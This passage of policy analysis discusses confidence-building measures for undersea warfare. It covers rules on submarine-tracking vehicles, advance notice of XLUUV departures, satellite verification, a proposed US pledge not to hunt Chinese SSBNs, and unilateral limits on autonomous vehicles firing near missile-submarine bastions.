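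Such rules would have to start almost from nothing, because Borchert and colleagues found that no system existed for managing undersea traffic beyond arrangements among NATO and its partners. A distance rule would also be hard to apply to a covert tracker, because the SSBN's crew could protest only if they detected it, and protesting would reveal that they had. The rules would therefore work best for accidental encounters and for vehicles whose owners did not mind them being detected.

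Navies could give advance notice of large anti-submarine exercises and unusual numbers of XLUUV departures without saying where the vehicles were going. They could also report the loss of a vehicle promptly, so that the other side did not mistake wreckage or an explosion for signs of an attack. Satellites could check some of this by counting vehicles at piers and watching for motherships leaving port. These checks would be most useful for detecting the crisis surge that Posen feared, because empty berths are easier to see than submerged vehicles. But sheds would hide some departures, and vehicles under about 12 m long could leave by road.

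The Carnegie Endowment wants the United States to declare that it will not hunt Chinese ballistic-missile submarines (SSBNs). American officials have sometimes suggested the opposite. In 2018 the head of US forces in the Pacific told Congress that China's armed SSBNs gave it a capability "that must be countered". China could not verify American intentions directly, but it could check whether American exercises and deployments were consistent with the promise. The promise would reassure China least during a war, when American submarines would have good reasons to enter the same waters to hunt attack submarines.

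A navy could program its vehicles never to fire inside a bastion, or require a person's approval for any attack on a submarine. Either limit would directly address the most dangerous mistakes, and the navy could adopt it without a rival's agreement. A rival could not verify compliance, because no navy would hand over its software and technicians could change the setting just before departure. The navy would therefore have to adopt the limit for its own benefit, to avoid starting a nuclear crisis by accident, and accept that some enemy attack submarines would escape.
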